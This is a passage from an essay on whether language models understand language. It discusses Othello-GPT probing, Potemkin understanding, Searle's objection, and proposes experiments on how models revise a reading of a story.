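One experiment that Beckmann and Queloz discuss avoids this problem. In the board game Othello, a move can turn over discs already on the board, so a disc that was black three moves ago may now be white. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. In one test, they left out of the training data every game that began with a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games. Probes could read the colour of every square from the model's state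 at the latest move. When the researchers edited that state to turn a disc over, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

So a model can apply later information to something earlier in games it has never seen, using an internal record of the result. But when a disc changes colour, as when a meeting moves to Monday, the facts change and the meaning of the earlier move stays the same. Othello is also a closed world with 64 squares. Towards the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then.

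The second premise depends on what counts as a pattern. In the narrowest sense, the model would have stored a reply to every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are $1{,}000^{20}=10^{60}$ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in $10^{30}$ makes sense, that leaves $10^{30}$ replies to store, which no model could do. But sceptics can mean something much broader by "pattern". For Anna, it could be any of these:

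| What the model might have learned | What would show that it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Words like "surgeon" and "ward" make hospital answers more likely | The model keeps Anna at the office when only a neighbour has had surgery |
| If someone is leaving and there is medical news about them, they are leaving hospital | The model also copes when it is a vet who is happy with Anna's new hip, and Anna turns out to be a dog |
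| If later text undermines an assumption, change everything that depended on it | No correct revision could show this |

The last row describes what it means to revise a reading. A sceptic who accepts it as a pattern agrees with the other side about what the model does and disagrees only about what to call it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on tasks that resemble invented languages, concedes that a model will always have seen something comparable at a high enough level of abstraction. It claims only that co-occurrence patterns among symbols can't explain how well the models followed the rules. The second premise is plausible if "surface patterns" means something like the first row, and false if it covers every regularity a model could learn. The word "pattern" may not separate models from people either, since *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that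 the two share mechanisms in everyday reasoning.

Even a very high score may come from pattern-matching. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. BERT did nearly as well as people, but other researchers then noticed that words like "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT is an old model, but any test of revision needs similar checks.

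Some errors suggest a deeper problem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find out. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and let $F_h$ be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

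$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model might not have, because its interpretation may lie outside $F_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, for when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets other cases wrong.

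"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that when seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Yet after defining a concept correctly, the models got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. (The published rate of 0.55 is scaled so that guessing counts as 1.) The models also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

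In a separate test, models judged examples they had just produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. All of these models are now old, and o3-mini's low figure suggests that some of the inconsistency may have since disappeared. The evidence about people is also weaker, because the researchers give examples of mistakes that no informed person would make but didn't test people on the same tasks.

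Similar failures occur when models revise a reading. Two Gemma models stated correctly that the highest score now decided the choice, then chose the candidate with the lower score. But people's reading mistakes are less orderly than the definition of a keystone requires. Someone can know that the deer ran into the woods and still think that the man was hunting it, so an inconsistent reading alone can't show that a model lacks understanding.

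### Understanding in kinds and degrees

Many researchers take a middle position. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that language models may have a new kind of understanding, based on statistical correlations at enormous scale, whereas people rely on compact models of cause and effect. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that models may understand language "in their own ways", depending on the criteria.

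Searle rejected an earlier version of this argument. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. But he writes that a computer's understanding, like his understanding of Chinese, "is zero". Someone who believes that understanding comes in degrees still has to explain why a language model has any.

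In its general form, the position also rules out very little. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate offers no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it. If a model revises correctly, we can call that understanding, and if it fails in a way no person would, we can call that a different kind of understanding. The position does rule out taking one bizarre error as proof that a model completely lacks understanding, or a fluent answer as proof that it understands as a person does. That is good advice, but it doesn't help us predict the results of experiments.

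Beckmann and Queloz's version is stricter because it ties each kind of understanding to a mechanism. To credit a model with tracking that Anna is now a patient, we would have to find an internal state that carries this information and show that changing that state changes the model's answers. If the model relied only on hospital vocabulary, it wouldn't qualify, however good its answers were.

They also argue that a model runs a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms side by side. One of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digits. When models judge logical arguments, a mechanism that follows the argument's form competes with others that react to its content, so models more readily accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one in which apples are vegetations and vegetations are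 institutions.

The theory could fit any result if we credit every success to a good mechanism and blame every failure on a bad one. It can avoid this by predicting in advance which cases will fail. One prediction, suggested by the apples example, is that models will more often ignore a correction when its content is implausible, even if the text makes clear that it is true.

We also can't require revision to have a single mechanism. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics about language models and linguistics, argues that a pattern in a system's behaviour can be real and explain things even if it doesn't correspond to any one mechanism. It adds that an overly flexible tool for reading internal states can find structure that isn't there. So a model could revise its readings even if researchers found no "revision circuit", and finding one with such a tool wouldn't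 be enough to establish revision.

### Where the sides would disagree

No experiment on revision will answer Searle's objection, because he already grants the behaviour and denies that running any program is enough for understanding. Experiments could still test whether models rely on surface patterns or have a more general ability. Three such experiments seem feasible with existing methods.

The first is to measure whether revision becomes harder in unfamiliar cases. Researchers would write ordinary stories like Anna's and strange ones with invented objects and customs. They would put the decisive fact either first, so that the model has nothing to revise, or last. If $A$ is accuracy, the extra cost of revising in a strange story is

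$$\Delta=(A^{\text{strange}}_{\text{first}}-A^{\text{strange}}_{\text{last}})-(A^{\text{ordinary}}_{\text{first}}-A^{\text{ordinary}}_{\text{last}})$$

Suppose a model scores 88% and 85% on the ordinary stories and 80% and 50% on the strange ones. Then $\Delta$ is 30 minus 3, or 27 points. Someone who thinks the model learned common twists from its training text would expect a large value like this, while someone who thinks it has a general ability to revise would expect a value near zero, even if the strange stories are harder overall. The ordinary stories mustn't be too easy, because scores close to 100% would hide any drop in score. People should take the same test, since they may also find strange twists harder.

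The second experiment would check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Researchers would ask ten questions that depend on the new reading, such as where Anna sleeps on Thursday, who will miss her, and whether she can carry a cake home. They would ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation. Suppose the model gets 80% of the answers right. If one reading governs all ten answers, about 80% of the stories should have ten right answers and the rest should have none. If each answer depends on its own cues and the errors are independent, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the stories would have ten right answers. Real results would fall in between, and a result near 11% would support Mancoridis and colleagues. But some readers of garden-path sentences also hold several incompatible readings, so the model should be compared with people's actual answers rather than with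 perfect consistency.

The third would use activation patching between the surgeon's message and the one about the neighbour's hip, and check all ten answers instead of one. Beckmann and Queloz's account suggests that if the model has tracked the change in Anna's situation, the patch should change the answers together, much as turning over one disc changed which moves Othello-GPT treated as legal. If the model relies on separate cues, the patch might change the answer about the people on the third floor to "patients" but not the answer that Anna's colleagues are signing a card. The researchers would have to use other stories to choose which states to replace, because with enough attempts they could probably find a patch that changes any set of answers.
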